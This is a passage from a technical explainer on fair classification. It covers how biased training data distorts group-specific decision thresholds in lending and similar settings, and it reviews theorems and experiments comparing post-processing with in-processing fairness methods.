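η = η̃ / (η̃ + r(1 − η̃)).

If defaulters and repayers are missing from the file at the same rate, the odds don't change and η̃ equals η. This helps explain why Ceccon and colleagues found that removing much of a disadvantaged group did little harm to fairness. They removed members regardless of outcome, which leaves fewer records to learn from but doesn't bias them.

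Developers cause the same distortion deliberately when they discard records of the common outcome to balance the classes. They can undo it because they know r and still have untouched records. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that one recalibration step on held-out data restored the probabilities to about their original quality. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) shows that Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, is generally a poor choice for this recalibration. A lender whose file was already missing its repayers when first examined has no untouched records to recalibrate on.

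### Which fairness criteria survive

The minority's remaining repayers are a random sample of all its repayers, so the true positive rate in the file is correct. The false positive rate is correct too, since no defaulters are missing. A classifier that satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds in the file therefore also satisfies it in the population.

Acceptance rates in the file differ from those in the population. The correct minority threshold accepts 47.9 percent of the minority but only 41.7 percent of the minority records in the file, because most of the people missing from the file are ones it would accept. Repayment rates among accepted applicants differ too. With a threshold of 1/2 on η, 65 percent of accepted minority applicants repay, but the rate in the file is 48 percent.

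The table shows what happens in the population when the lender learns its score from this file, assuming the file has unlimited records. The second and third columns give the true probability an applicant needs for approval.

| How the lender sets thresholds | Majority needs η above | Minority needs η above | Majority accepted | Minority accepted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parity thresholds on the correct score | 0.521 | 0.417 | 47.9% | 47.9% | 25.96% |
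| The same thresholds on the distorted score | 0.521 | 0.588 | 47.9% | 26.5% | 25.98% |
| 1/2 for everyone on the distorted score | 0.500 | 0.667 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 26.44% |
| Tuned for demographic parity in the file | 0.551 | 0.391 | 44.9% | 51.1% | 26.26% |
| Tuned for equal opportunity in the file | 0.543 | 0.435 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 26.01% |

When the lender tunes for demographic parity, it lowers the minority's threshold until the acceptance rates in the file match. This overshoots in the population, where the minority's acceptance rate is then 6 points higher than the majority's. The lender can avoid this by measuring acceptance rates on a complete list of applicants, which does not require knowing who repaid. Its thresholds then correspond to true probabilities of 0.554 and 0.443, and its error is 26.06 percent. It accepts 44.6 percent of each group, so parity holds exactly, but it accepts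 fewer people than it should because it still underestimates the minority's chances of repaying.

Tuning for equal opportunity gives both groups a true positive rate of 70.5 percent, in the file and in the population. It also cuts the lender's error in the population from 26.44 percent, with no fairness requirement, to 26.01 percent. In its own file, the lender would instead see the error rise from 24.7 to 25.9 percent, because the file counts many good minority applicants as bad risks.

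Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, conclude that researchers should measure accuracy against an ideal, unbiased distribution instead of the biased data. They prove that whenever a fair classifier looks inaccurate on the given data, it is both fair and optimal on some ideal distribution. That distribution need not be the real population, so researchers still have to show that the data are biased in the relevant way.

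### When past decisions chose the records

Equal opportunity still holds only because the repayers missing from the file are missing at random. Past loan officers don't refuse people at random. Suppose they refused every minority applicant with a repayment probability below 0.3 and accepted every majority applicant. The score is then correct for everyone in the file, since the officers didn't favor repayers over defaulters among people with the same features. But the file now lacks the minority repayers with probabilities below 0.3, who are the most likely to fall below a threshold.

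With a single threshold of 1/2, the true positive rates in the file are 75 percent for the majority and 71 percent for the minority, but the minority's rate in the population is 61 percent. A lender that equalizes the rates in the file chooses thresholds of 0.504 for the majority and 0.479 for the minority, and believes that both groups have a rate of 74.6 percent. In the population, the minority's rate is 64.1 percent, so the lender has closed only about a quarter of the gap.

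In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) use "residual unfairness" for the gap that remains in the population after a classifier is adjusted to be fair on the sample. They prove that this gap equals the difference between the groups in how far the sample's true positive rate is from the population's. Under certain conditions, the gap disadvantages the same group that past decisions treated more harshly. This happens because harsher screening lets in only the strongest members of a group, so the group looks easier to accept in the sample than it is in the population.

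Kallus and Zhou illustrate this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half from each of two groups. Past lenders had approved each applicant with a probability equal to that person's chance of repaying, and the data included outcomes only for approved loans. Kallus and Zhou gave the lender the ideal score and examined the full range of trade-offs between false positives and false negatives. For every threshold on the advantaged group, the approved loans gave a higher matching threshold for the disadvantaged group than the full data would. This error occurred despite the ideal score and the very large sample.

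The same selection occurs wherever a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Courts learn whether a defendant will fail to appear only if they release that defendant, and child welfare agencies train risk tools on cases that caseworkers chose to investigate. Kallus and Zhou also studied New York's police stops under the Stop, Question and Frisk policy and found that adjusting for fairness in the police's records perpetuated the policy's injustices.

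### When a fairness requirement recovers the best rule

In the two-group example, equal opportunity repaired most of the damage from missing repayers. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, give conditions under which it repairs all of it. Under those conditions, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity in the biased data is also the most accurate of all rules in the population.

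Their model makes strong assumptions:

- The best rule for each group accepts the same share of that group.
- That rule is wrong with the same probability e for everyone in both groups. True probabilities therefore take only two values, 1 − e for people it accepts and e for people it refuses, and the groups have equal base rates.
- The majority's data are sound. The file keeps a share r₊ of the minority's positives and r₋ of its negatives, at random, and then records a share ν of the remaining positives as negatives.
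- The rule can use group membership, and the records are unlimited.

With p₀ for the minority's share of the population, the best rule is recovered if

(1 − p₀)(1 − 2e) + p₀[(1 − e)(1 − 2ν)r₊ − e r₋] > 0 and

(1 − p₀)(1 − 2e) + p₀[(1 − e)r₋ − e(1 − 2ν)r₊] > 0.

If the first inequality fails, refusing everyone looks better than the best rule on the biased data. If the second fails, accepting everyone looks better. Both inequalities hold for any amount of data loss and mislabeling short of 100 percent when the minority is at most a quarter of the population and e is below 1/3.

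Suppose a population of 1,000 includes 200 minority members. In each group, half are likely repayers, who repay two times in three, and the other half repay one time in three. The sample includes every minority member who defaulted but only a third of those who repaid. Among the minority's likely repayers, the sample then has about 22 who repaid and 33 who defaulted, so refusing the whole minority looks sensible.

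| Rule | Majority errors | Minority errors in the file | Total | Meets equal opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept likely repayers in both groups | 267 | 44 | 311 | Yes |
| Accept likely repayers in the majority, refuse the whole minority | 267 | 33 | 300 | No |
| Refuse everyone | 400 | 33 | 433 | Yes |
| Accept everyone | 400 | 100 | 500 | Yes |

Without a fairness requirement, the lender refuses the whole minority and appears to avoid 11 errors. Under equal opportunity, it could refuse the whole minority only by refusing the whole majority as well, which would add 133 errors, so it goes back to the best rule.

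The proof first shows that the best rule meets equal opportunity in the biased file, because the file loses or mislabels repayers regardless of whether the rule would accept them. Second, any other fair rule can be improved, without changing either group's true positive rate, until in each group it only adds people to those the best rule accepts or only removes them. Equal opportunity then requires the change to be the same size in both groups. Third, the error in the file changes linearly with the size of that change, so the lowest error must come from the best rule, from refusing everyone or from accepting everyone.

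Requiring demographic parity on a biased sample can rule out a classifier that makes no mistakes. In Blum and Stangl's example, half the members of each of two groups are positive, but the sample is missing half of one group's positives. The perfect classifier accepts a third of that group's records in the sample and half of the other's, which violates demographic parity.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, reach the theorem by another route that connects it to group thresholds. Under Blum and Stangl's model, the minority's distorted score is

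η̃ = (1 − ν)η / ((1 − c)η + c), where c = r₋/r₊,

which becomes the formula for missing repayers when ν = 0 and r₋ = 1. This transformation preserves the ranking within a group, so the best fair rule on the biased data is still a threshold on η for each group. In Blum and Stangl's population, any threshold between e and 1 − e gives the same decisions. Recovery only requires both thresholds to land in that range.

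This explains why the theorem needs such an artificial population. When true probabilities are spread out, as in the two-group example, a slightly wrong threshold changes some decisions. Sharma and Deshpande relax the assumptions in several ways:

- The error rate can vary from person to person, up to a limit below 1/2, if the groups still have equal base rates. When the error rate is uniform, the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.
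- For any population, they consider a rule that may decline to decide about people with probabilities near 1/2. If that rule meets equal opportunity among the people it does decide about, and the inequalities hold, then the best fair rule from biased data makes the same decisions for those people. It may be wrong about the rest.
- For restricted types of model, recovery is possible if the best model would stay best after small changes to the probabilities. The file must then keep positives and negatives at nearly equal rates.

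They also give exact conditions for recovery under demographic parity, which seems to contradict Blum and Stangl's example. The results differ because their proof measures parity on the population's distribution of features, much as a lender might measure acceptance rates on a complete list of applicants. For the 1,000 people above, parity measured that way would recover the best rule, but parity measured in the file would not.

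### Wrong labels

A dataset can also include everyone and still record some outcomes wrongly. Ceccon and colleagues mention crime data that reflect where police make arrests, and medical records that miss illnesses in patients who get poor care. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital that uses past health-care costs in place of medical need. If a minority group has had less access to care, its members may have to be sicker than other patients to be selected, even under equalized odds.

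Suppose the file records a share ν of the minority's repayers as defaulters. The learned score is then

η̃ = (1 − ν)η.

Mislabeling repayers as defaulters does more damage than losing the same share of repayers, because each mislabeled person also adds a false default. With ν = 1/2, the minority's correct threshold of 0.417 becomes 0.208 on the distorted score. Applying 0.417 to that score is equivalent to requiring a true probability of 0.833. Nobody in the minority has a probability above 0.8, so the lender would refuse them all.

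Mislabeling also differs in which fairness criteria remain reliable. If repayers are mislabeled as defaulters at random, the recorded repayers are still a representative sample of the real ones, so measured true positive rates are correct. Measured false positive rates are wrong because some recorded defaulters repaid. Blum and Stangl point out that even a perfect rule then violates equalized odds in the recorded data, so enforcing equalized odds excludes that rule.

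The sample gives correct acceptance rates, since nobody is missing from it. Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity is limited here much as it is with missing records, but this appears to be wrong. When the best rule makes no mistakes, Sharma and Deshpande's condition for recovery under demographic parity reduces to 2 × p₀ × ν < 1, which always holds for a minority. In the two-group example with ν = 1/2, demographic parity and equal opportunity give the same thresholds, 0.568 and 0.455 on the true probability. With these thresholds, the lender accepts 43 percent of each group and has an error rate of 26.2 percent. With no fairness requirement, it refuses the whole minority and has an error rate of 28 percent.

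### What happened in experiments

Akpinar and colleagues tested Blum and Stangl's theorem with limited data. They simulated a population with a 20 percent minority and three features, in which even the best rule is wrong 40 percent of the time. They deleted varying shares of the minority's positive examples from the training data, trained a seven-parameter logistic regression under equalized odds, and compared its decisions with the best rule's on test data with no deletions. The theorem's conditions held at every level of deletion, so with unlimited data the model and the best rule should always agree.

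| Training records | Average agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

These figures are averages over 50 runs and all levels of deletion. With 300 records and 90 percent of the minority's positives missing, the fair model agreed with the best rule on only about 64 percent of the minority. With 3,000 records, a model with no fairness requirement did better than the fair model whenever 20 percent or fewer of those positives were missing. A less noisy problem would presumably need fewer records, but this test used only one noise level.

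Repeating the experiment with equalized odds post-processing gave very similar results, and with 30,000 records the thresholds mostly reproduced the best rule. In the smallest samples, the method sometimes could not run because the model gave everyone in some group the same decision. This happened in 5 of 50 runs with 90 percent of the minority's positives missing and in 8 with 95 percent missing.

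Other faults in the data caused more trouble, even with 30,000 records:

- When the base rate was 50 percent in the minority and 80 percent in the majority, and the file lacked 40 percent of the minority's positives, the model trained under equalized odds agreed with the best rule on only 42 percent of the minority. The best rule doesn't meet equalized odds in such a population, so part of this disagreement is the price of the requirement and would remain with perfect data.
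- When the minority's labels were noisier or less noisy than the majority's, agreement on the minority fell as the difference grew.
- When one feature was missing for many minority members, post-processing chose poor thresholds for the unbiased test data. The missing feature pushed the minority's scores toward their average, which created a small disparity in the training data. Post-processing had to remove all of it, at the expense of decisions that had been right. The in-processing method could tolerate a little disparity and stayed close to the best rule at most levels of missing data.

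Given enough records and equal base rates, group-specific thresholds worked even when positives were missing, but not when a feature was damaged, because the scores had then lost information about one group.

Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, ran a broader test on the Adult income data, a bank marketing data set, COMPAS, German credit and one synthetic population. They separately varied the shares of the disadvantaged group's positives and negatives that they kept, each from 10 to 100 percent, for 100 combinations. In another ten settings, they relabeled between 0 and 90 percent of the group's positives as negatives. They trained each method five times per setting and tested it on the original data.

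Many fair methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias increased, and ordinary logistic regression was often fairer. Reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient remained stable. Reweighing weights each combination of group and outcome to make the two statistically independent. Adaptive reweighing adjusts such weights during training. Exponentiated gradient turns the fairness requirement into a series of weighted training problems and mixes the resulting models at random. The unfairness of equalized odds post-processing also stayed steady on every data set except German credit, which has only 1,000 records.

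Reweighing is stable partly because it implicitly assumes that the groups have equal base rates. In the two-group example, it would treat the minority's base rate as 48 percent with complete data and 46 percent with half the minority's repayers missing, although the true rate is 40 percent.

Sharma, Deshpande and Shah prove that the reweighed loss in the biased file stays within fixed multiples of the true loss, however many positives are missing. The multiples depend on α, the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome divided by the size of the largest. In the two-group example α is 0.2, so the reweighed loss is only guaranteed to be between one hundredth and twenty times the true loss. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is, but they are also limited, because the researchers treated the original data as unbiased, and the COMPAS data record arrests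 rather than crimes.

### Why the correction needs outside knowledge

All of the exact corrections use r or ν, and neither can be estimated from the file. If half the repayers are missing from the records of a minority group with a 40 percent base rate, those records can be exactly the same as the complete records of a minority group with a 25 percent base rate, so no statistical test on them can tell the two cases apart.

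If the losses are random, r can be calculated from an outside figure for the base rate. In the file, the minority's odds of repayment are 25 to 75, or 1/3. If a survey or a credit bureau shows that the true base rate is 40 percent, the true odds are 2/3. Dividing the odds in the file by the true odds gives r = 1/2.

Blum and Stangl instead estimate the loss from the majority's base rate, which is correct in their model because they assume that the groups have equal base rates. In the two-group example, this would give r = 1/3. The lender would then lower the minority's threshold on the distorted score to 0.192 instead of 0.263. A distorted score of 0.192 corresponds to a true probability of 0.323, so the lender would accept 60 percent of the minority. Smaller mistakes about r also matter. The lender accepts 55 percent of the minority if it assumes r = 0.4 and 42 percent if it assumes r =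 0.6.

The lender must also know what kind of error it is correcting. Suppose a quarter of a minority are positive, but the data omit two thirds of the negatives and label half of the positives as negative. Blum and Stangl show that a quarter of the remaining records are still labeled positive, so checking the base rate does not reveal the problem. Yet on these data, refusing the whole minority looks as accurate as the best rule, even when the features separate positives from negatives perfectly. In this case, equal opportunity still recovers the best rule if Blum and Stangl's inequalities hold, but reweighing by base rates does not.

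If past decisions determined who is in the records, a single value of r isn't enough. Kallus and Zhou correct the measured error rates by giving more weight to the kinds of people whom past decisions tended to exclude. This requires benchmark data on the features, but not the outcomes, of the population to which the lender will apply the rule. It can't help with applicants of a type that was never accepted, because there are no outcomes to reweight.

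The lender has to collect new outcomes for those applicants. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) studies a firm that sets group-specific thresholds from biased data and uses limited exploration to correct its estimates. A lender explores by granting some loans that it would refuse under its current thresholds. Lending to someone with a 0.35 chance of repaying causes 0.3 more errors on average than refusing, but the lender learns an outcome that its old records could not contain.

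## How well do learned thresholds work on real data?

Because η is unknown for real people, researchers can judge group thresholds only by fitting them and rival methods to the same records and comparing the results on new ones. Many such comparisons have seemed to favor more elaborate methods, especially in-processing. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) corrected two common errors in these comparisons and got a different result.

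### Two errors in earlier comparisons

One error is to compare methods that leave different amounts of disparity. In-processing methods rarely equalize error rates exactly, while researchers usually set group thresholds to meet equalized odds exactly because there is a simple algorithm for doing so. In the two-group example, exact equalized odds raises the error rate from 25.75 to 29.28 percent and requires a coin toss for many majority applicants. If the lender instead lets the true and false positive rates differ by up to 5 points between groups, thresholds of 0.512 for the majority and 0.447 for the minority suffice, with no coin toss, and the error rate is 25.83 percent. An in-processing method that left a 5-point gap could therefore have an error rate more than 3 points lower than exact thresholds, even if it were no better than thresholds allowed the same gap.

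The other error is to compare a fairness method built on a strong model with thresholds set on a weaker model's scores. The fairness method may then perform better only because its scores are better.

Cruz and Hardt handle both problems with a procedure they call unprocessing, because it roughly reverses post-processing:

1. Train many models, some with a fairness method and some without, and keep the scores that each one produces.
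2. For each model, ignore fairness and find the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy on validation records, which the model did not train on. This is the unprocessing step. It shows how accurate the model's scores would be without a fairness requirement.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Using only that model's scores, find the best group thresholds for each permitted gap in error rates, from zero upward in steps of one percentage point.
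5. Compare these threshold rules with all the original models on a third set of records.

In the two-group example, unprocessing moves the fair rule's thresholds back to 1/2 and recovers the 25.75 percent error rate, because the scores are intact. If a fairness method had damaged the scores during training, no choice of thresholds would recover that accuracy.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used four standard learning methods, alone and with five pre-processing and in-processing fairness methods, for a total of 20 combinations. They trained 50 versions of each with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 models per task. Five tasks, including predicting a person's income, commuting time and health coverage, came from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. These data sets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records and four racial groups. They repeated the five tasks with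 only Black and white people, and added a task from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which has about 49,000 records. In total, they trained 11,000 models on 11 tasks.

On every task, applying thresholds to the scores of the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95 percent confidence intervals. Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample, in which post-processing misses the best fair rule, did not appear in practice. Cruz and Hardt suspect the reason is that good models for tabular data produce scores close to η. The most accurate model always used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

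They also unprocessed the models from the two best in-processing methods for the income task. The accuracy and disparity of these models then fell in the same range as those of models trained without a fairness requirement. So the fairness training had mostly changed which people were accepted and had little effect on the quality of the scores. Thresholds are also faster to compute. Finding them usually takes a few seconds once the scores exist, while two of the in-processing methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary model.

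Fairness methods still helped on three of the five census tasks with four groups, where combining one with gradient boosting gave slightly more accurate scores than any ordinary model. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may explain some of the gain.

The main limitation of the study is that its conditions made thresholds easy to estimate. The researchers set them on a fifth of each census data set, or at least 120,000 records. A group that made up only 5 percent of the records would have 6,000, so its measured acceptance rate would have a standard error of at most 0.65 percentage points. The researchers left out the German credit data, partly because it has only 1,000 records, and COMPAS because of flaws in how the data were gathered. On MEPS, with 10,020 validation records, the thresholds again did as well as any other method, but the confidence intervals were the widest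 in the study.

Some of the tasks were also weak tests because they had little disparity for any method to remove. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model's gap in error rates was below 10 points on four of the five census tasks and below 1 point on two of them. All the data were tabular, and the only fairness criterion was equalized odds.

### Smaller and more varied data

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested one threshold method, the ThresholdOptimizer in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. Narla ran eight evaluations on data from seven sources: COMPAS, census incomes, law students' bar exam results (used twice), consumer loans, agricultural business loans, MEPS, and school students' grades. For each evaluation, Narla trained two or three models, giving 21 combinations of model and data, and measured demographic disparity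 before and after the method set thresholds for demographic parity.

Disparity fell in only 9 of the 14 combinations where it had been above 20 points. Counting the law data once changes the count to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12. Disparity rose in 3 of the 4 combinations where it had been below 5 points. Narla concludes that a developer should measure the disparity before intervening, and that thresholds can create disparity where there was little.

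The five failures at high disparity have other explanations. Four come from COMPAS and the census data, where Narla measured disparity as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates, however small those groups were. The COMPAS test records included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one has an acceptance rate of either 0 or 100 percent, so that one defendant can determine the gap for the whole data set. One reported gap, 71.4 points, equals five sevenths after rounding, which a comparison of one person with seven could produce. Narla then repeated the measurement without groups of fewer than 30 test records.

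| Data and model | All groups, before → after | Groups of 30 or more, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 85.7 → 57.1 | 36.1 → 20.0 |
| Census, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Census, random forest | 29.0 → 19.3 | 27.6 → 17.7 |
| Census, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 |

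Disparity now falls in all six rows. The excluded groups held only 8 of the 1,235 COMPAS test records and 30 of the 20,000 census ones. But five of the six remaining gaps are above 10 points, the level Narla treats as broadly acceptable. Some of this is probably noise. The acceptance rate of a group with 30 test records has a standard error of up to 9 points, and the largest gap among several groups tends to involve the noisiest ones. Dropping small groups makes the measurement more reliable, but then nobody checks how the rule treats the people in them.

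The evidence that thresholds harm models with little disparity is weaker. The four combinations come from two sets of loan records. Disparity rose from 1.8 to 1.9 points in one, from 0.5 to 1.6 in another and from 0.9 to 3.1 in a third, and it fell from 2.4 to 1.8 in the fourth. All of these disparities are far below 10 points. Under the optimal rule, a lender who tolerated a gap of 5 points would have kept the single threshold in every case.

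As Narla acknowledges, the experiment also changed the objective when it added the fairness constraint. The original models used the ordinary threshold of 1/2, while the ThresholdOptimizer was set to maximize balanced accuracy, which favors a threshold near the base rate when one outcome is rare. About 20 percent of the consumer loans defaulted. Gradient boosting originally flagged fewer than 4 percent of these borrowers as likely defaulters, and after the intervention it flagged about 40 percent in every income band. For agricultural loans, the share rose from about 2 percent to between 16 and 19 percent.

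A change of this size can widen the gap without any unfair treatment, because sampling error grows too. In a group of 300 people, the standard error is 0.8 points if a model flags 2 percent of them and 2.2 points if it flags 17 percent. The result also depends on how the gap is measured. For agricultural loans, the largest gap in flagging rates more than tripled, but the ratio of the partnerships' rate to the corporations' rate moved closer to equality, from 0.65 to 1.04.

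The reported accuracy losses combine the effects of the same two changes. On the law data, gradient boosting lost 15.9 points of accuracy and logistic regression 14.8, compared with 0.21 points for the ideal rule in the two-group example. Much of that loss probably comes from the switch to balanced accuracy. Narla did not test a model that maximizes balanced accuracy with no fairness requirement, which would separate the two effects.

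### Why thresholds fitted on training records fail

The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted students' grades. The demographic disparity between boys and girls rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points when Narla set the thresholds on the model's training records. When Narla set them on a held-out quarter of those records instead, the disparity fell to 0.7 points. For the MEPS random forest, thresholds from training records raised the disparity from 8.9 to 25.3 points, while thresholds from held-out records cut it from 8.6 to 3.7.

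A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random draw that contains about 63 percent of the training records, and it usually grows until it correctly predicts the outcome of every record in that draw. Narla's forests correctly predicted the outcomes of every student in the training data and 99.6 percent of the people in MEPS.

The two-group example shows why this is a problem even when the forest is excellent. Suppose that, for each person, the trees that did not see that person in training predict η on average. New applicants then receive the ideal score, η. But for each person in the training data, 63 percent of the trees have memorized the outcome, so the person scores 0.63 + 0.37η if they repaid and 0.37η if they defaulted. Every repayer in the training data therefore scores at least 0.63, and every defaulter at most 0.37.

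A lender that wants equal opportunity finds nothing to correct in the training data, because a single threshold of 1/2 accepts every repayer in both groups. Among new applicants, the same threshold gives true positive rates of 75 percent for the majority and 61 percent for the minority.

If the lender wants demographic parity, it does find a disparity in the training records, because a memorized model accepts only the repayers, who make up 50 percent of the majority and 40 percent of the minority. To close this 10-point gap with the fewest errors on those records, the lender accepts another 10 percent of the minority, the defaulters with the highest scores, which lowers the minority's threshold to 0.20. Among new applicants, that threshold accepts 75 percent of the minority, compared with 50 percent of the majority, so the lender has replaced a 12.5-point gap with a 25-point gap in the other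 direction. With held-out records, whose scores are η, it would have found the correct thresholds of 0.521 for the majority and 0.417 for the minority.

So memorization hides a disparity in error rates. A disparity in acceptance rates stays visible, but memorization makes the lender correct it by the wrong amount. Narla's figures, which are for demographic parity, are consistent with this.

The student dataset covers only 395 students, too few to show how well held-out thresholds work. If Narla tested on a fifth of them, as with COMPAS, the test set had about 40 boys and 40 girls, and a gap between groups of that size has a standard error of about 11 points. The measured gap of 0.7 points was therefore partly luck, although the rise to 36.3 points is probably too large to be due to chance alone. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, which memorize less, thresholds chosen on held-out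 records reduced disparity less than thresholds chosen on the training records in all four cases Narla checked, probably because splitting the data left fewer records for training and for choosing thresholds.

### The same problem during training

Memorization can also make in-processing ineffective. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow toolkit that aims at equal opportunity. MinDiff penalizes the network during training for scoring the positives of the two groups differently. A network with enough parameters can fit every training record, giving all positives a score near 1 whatever their group. The penalty then disappears, although the network may still treat the groups very differently on new data.

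In one experiment, networks had to recognize blond hair in photographs of male and female celebrities. Only 15 percent of the people were blond, and only 6 percent of those were men. In the smallest network reported, which could not fit the training data perfectly, the strongest MinDiff penalty reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 48.8 to 37.1 points. In the largest network, it reduced the gap only from 42.5 to 41.6 points. That network fitted its training data perfectly less than halfway through training, which left nothing for MinDiff to correct.

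The researchers then used validation photographs to set a threshold for each group, choosing the pair with the lowest error that kept the gap within 10 points. The results for the largest network were:

| Training | Error with group thresholds |
|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.07% |
| MinDiff, stopping training early | 4.70% |
| MinDiff with flooding | 4.67% |

Flooding reverses the direction of training whenever the loss falls below a set level, so the network never fits its data perfectly. The comparison does not include a network trained with flooding and no fairness penalty, so the improvement over thresholds on an ordinary network may come entirely from better scores and not from MinDiff. Cruz and Hardt warn about this confusion of base models. If the validation set has the same make-up as the full data, it also contains only about 180 blond men, and a true positive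 rate of 60 percent measured on them has a standard error of 3.7 points.

On a second set of photographs, which show birds against land and water backgrounds, MinDiff again helped small networks and had almost no effect on large ones. Flooding did little, but early stopping and a penalty on large weights helped, so the best way to prevent memorization depends on the data.

### Thresholds against newer training methods

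Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, had already reported that thresholds with some randomness near the cut-off performed about as well as in-processing under demographic parity, including for deep neural networks. Their guarantee on the disparity requires a sample separate from the training records, and it is loose. With 10,000 such records and two groups, it guarantees only that the disparity will be less than 39 points above the target, with 95 percent probability.

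More recent comparisons give mixed results. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) compares FairBayes, which applies the threshold formulas of Zeng and colleagues to a trained model, with two in-processing methods. EPO treats accuracy and fairness as two objectives and searches for good compromises, and FairBiNN solves one optimization problem nested inside another. Sakata and Fukuchi tested the methods on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and two tabular data sets, Adult and COMPAS. For each method, they measured the area covered by its combinations of accuracy and demographic disparity, where a larger area means better combinations.

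| Data | Group thresholds (FairBayes) | EPO | FairBiNN | Group thresholds on reshaped features (GFB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.816 |

Group thresholds did better than both in-processing methods on Adult, worse than both on UTKFace and COMPAS, and between the two on CelebA. The differences were often small compared with the variation between the five runs. On COMPAS, for example, the averages for thresholds and FairBiNN differed by 0.081, while their standard deviations were 0.084 and 0.074.

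A second measure captures how many poor combinations of accuracy and fairness a method produces. Thresholds beat both in-processing methods, EPO and FairBiNN, on this measure for all four data sets. Developers have to retrain EPO and FairBiNN for each trade-off they want to try, and some of the resulting models were bad. With thresholds, they can train one model and then vary the trade-off smoothly.

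The last column of the table shows Sakata and Fukuchi's own method, which also applies group-specific thresholds as its final step. During training, it reshapes the features so that people whose decisions depend on the fairness requirement have scores close to the thresholds for exact parity. The lender can then regain accuracy quickly as it relaxes the requirement. The method covered a larger area than FairBayes on all four data sets, with the biggest gain on CelebA. No method can beat thresholds on the true η for the same features, so the gain suggests that an ordinary network's scores could be improved, particularly for images.

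FairBayes might also have done better with thresholds chosen on held-out records. The published algorithm searches for thresholds on the same data set that trained the network. If the experiments followed it, some of the thresholds were based on scores for records that the network had partly memorized.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, combined in-processing with output adjustment. They trained models with a fairness requirement until the disparity fell to a set level, then adjusted the models' outputs to remove more of it. On two tabular data sets with four or more possible outcomes, the combination usually performed between in-processing alone and adjustment alone. The adjustments do not use a person's group when making the decision, so they are not strictly group-specific thresholds.

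### An early-warning system at a college

Benchmarks compare methods that researchers have tuned carefully, but an institution that buys a model may have to adjust its outputs with simpler rules. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation using the records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario, Canada. Such colleges buy software that predicts which new students will complete their programs, and advisers contact the students it predicts will not. The researchers could not test the vendor's model, so they trained a similar one and treated it as closed. Its error rates may differ from those of the real system.

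The positive decision here is a prediction of success, which means that nobody contacts the student. The model predicted success for 75.6 percent of domestic students and 91.6 percent of international students. Three of the methods that the researchers tested work by moving the cut-off:

| Rule | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Predictions changed, out of 42,138 |
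|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 75.6% | 91.6% | |
| One new cut-off for everyone | 79.4% | 91.6% | 942 |
| Different cut-offs, favoring the smaller group | 71.3% | 92.1% | 1,141 |
| A cut-off for each group that aims to accept half of it | 47.0% | 43.6% | 15,485 |

The last rule brought the two groups' rates closest together, but only by flagging more than half of all students. The share of successful international students whom the model correctly predicted to succeed fell from 98.1 to 50.0 percent. The researchers estimate that a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to assign about 100 flagged students to each adviser, which would make the list useless for deciding whom to help first.

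This failure comes from the 50 percent target, which the researchers chose when adapting a method designed for a different purpose. Demographic parity does not require that rate. The original cut-off predicted success for 82 percent of students. Group-specific cut-offs that did the same for 82 percent of each group would also satisfy parity. They would flag 18 percent of students, within the 8 to 25 percent that the researchers consider realistic for advisers, and would change about 3,300 predictions instead of 15,485. The optimal thresholds give every group the rate that adds the fewest errors, which would not normally be as far from the original as 50 percent.

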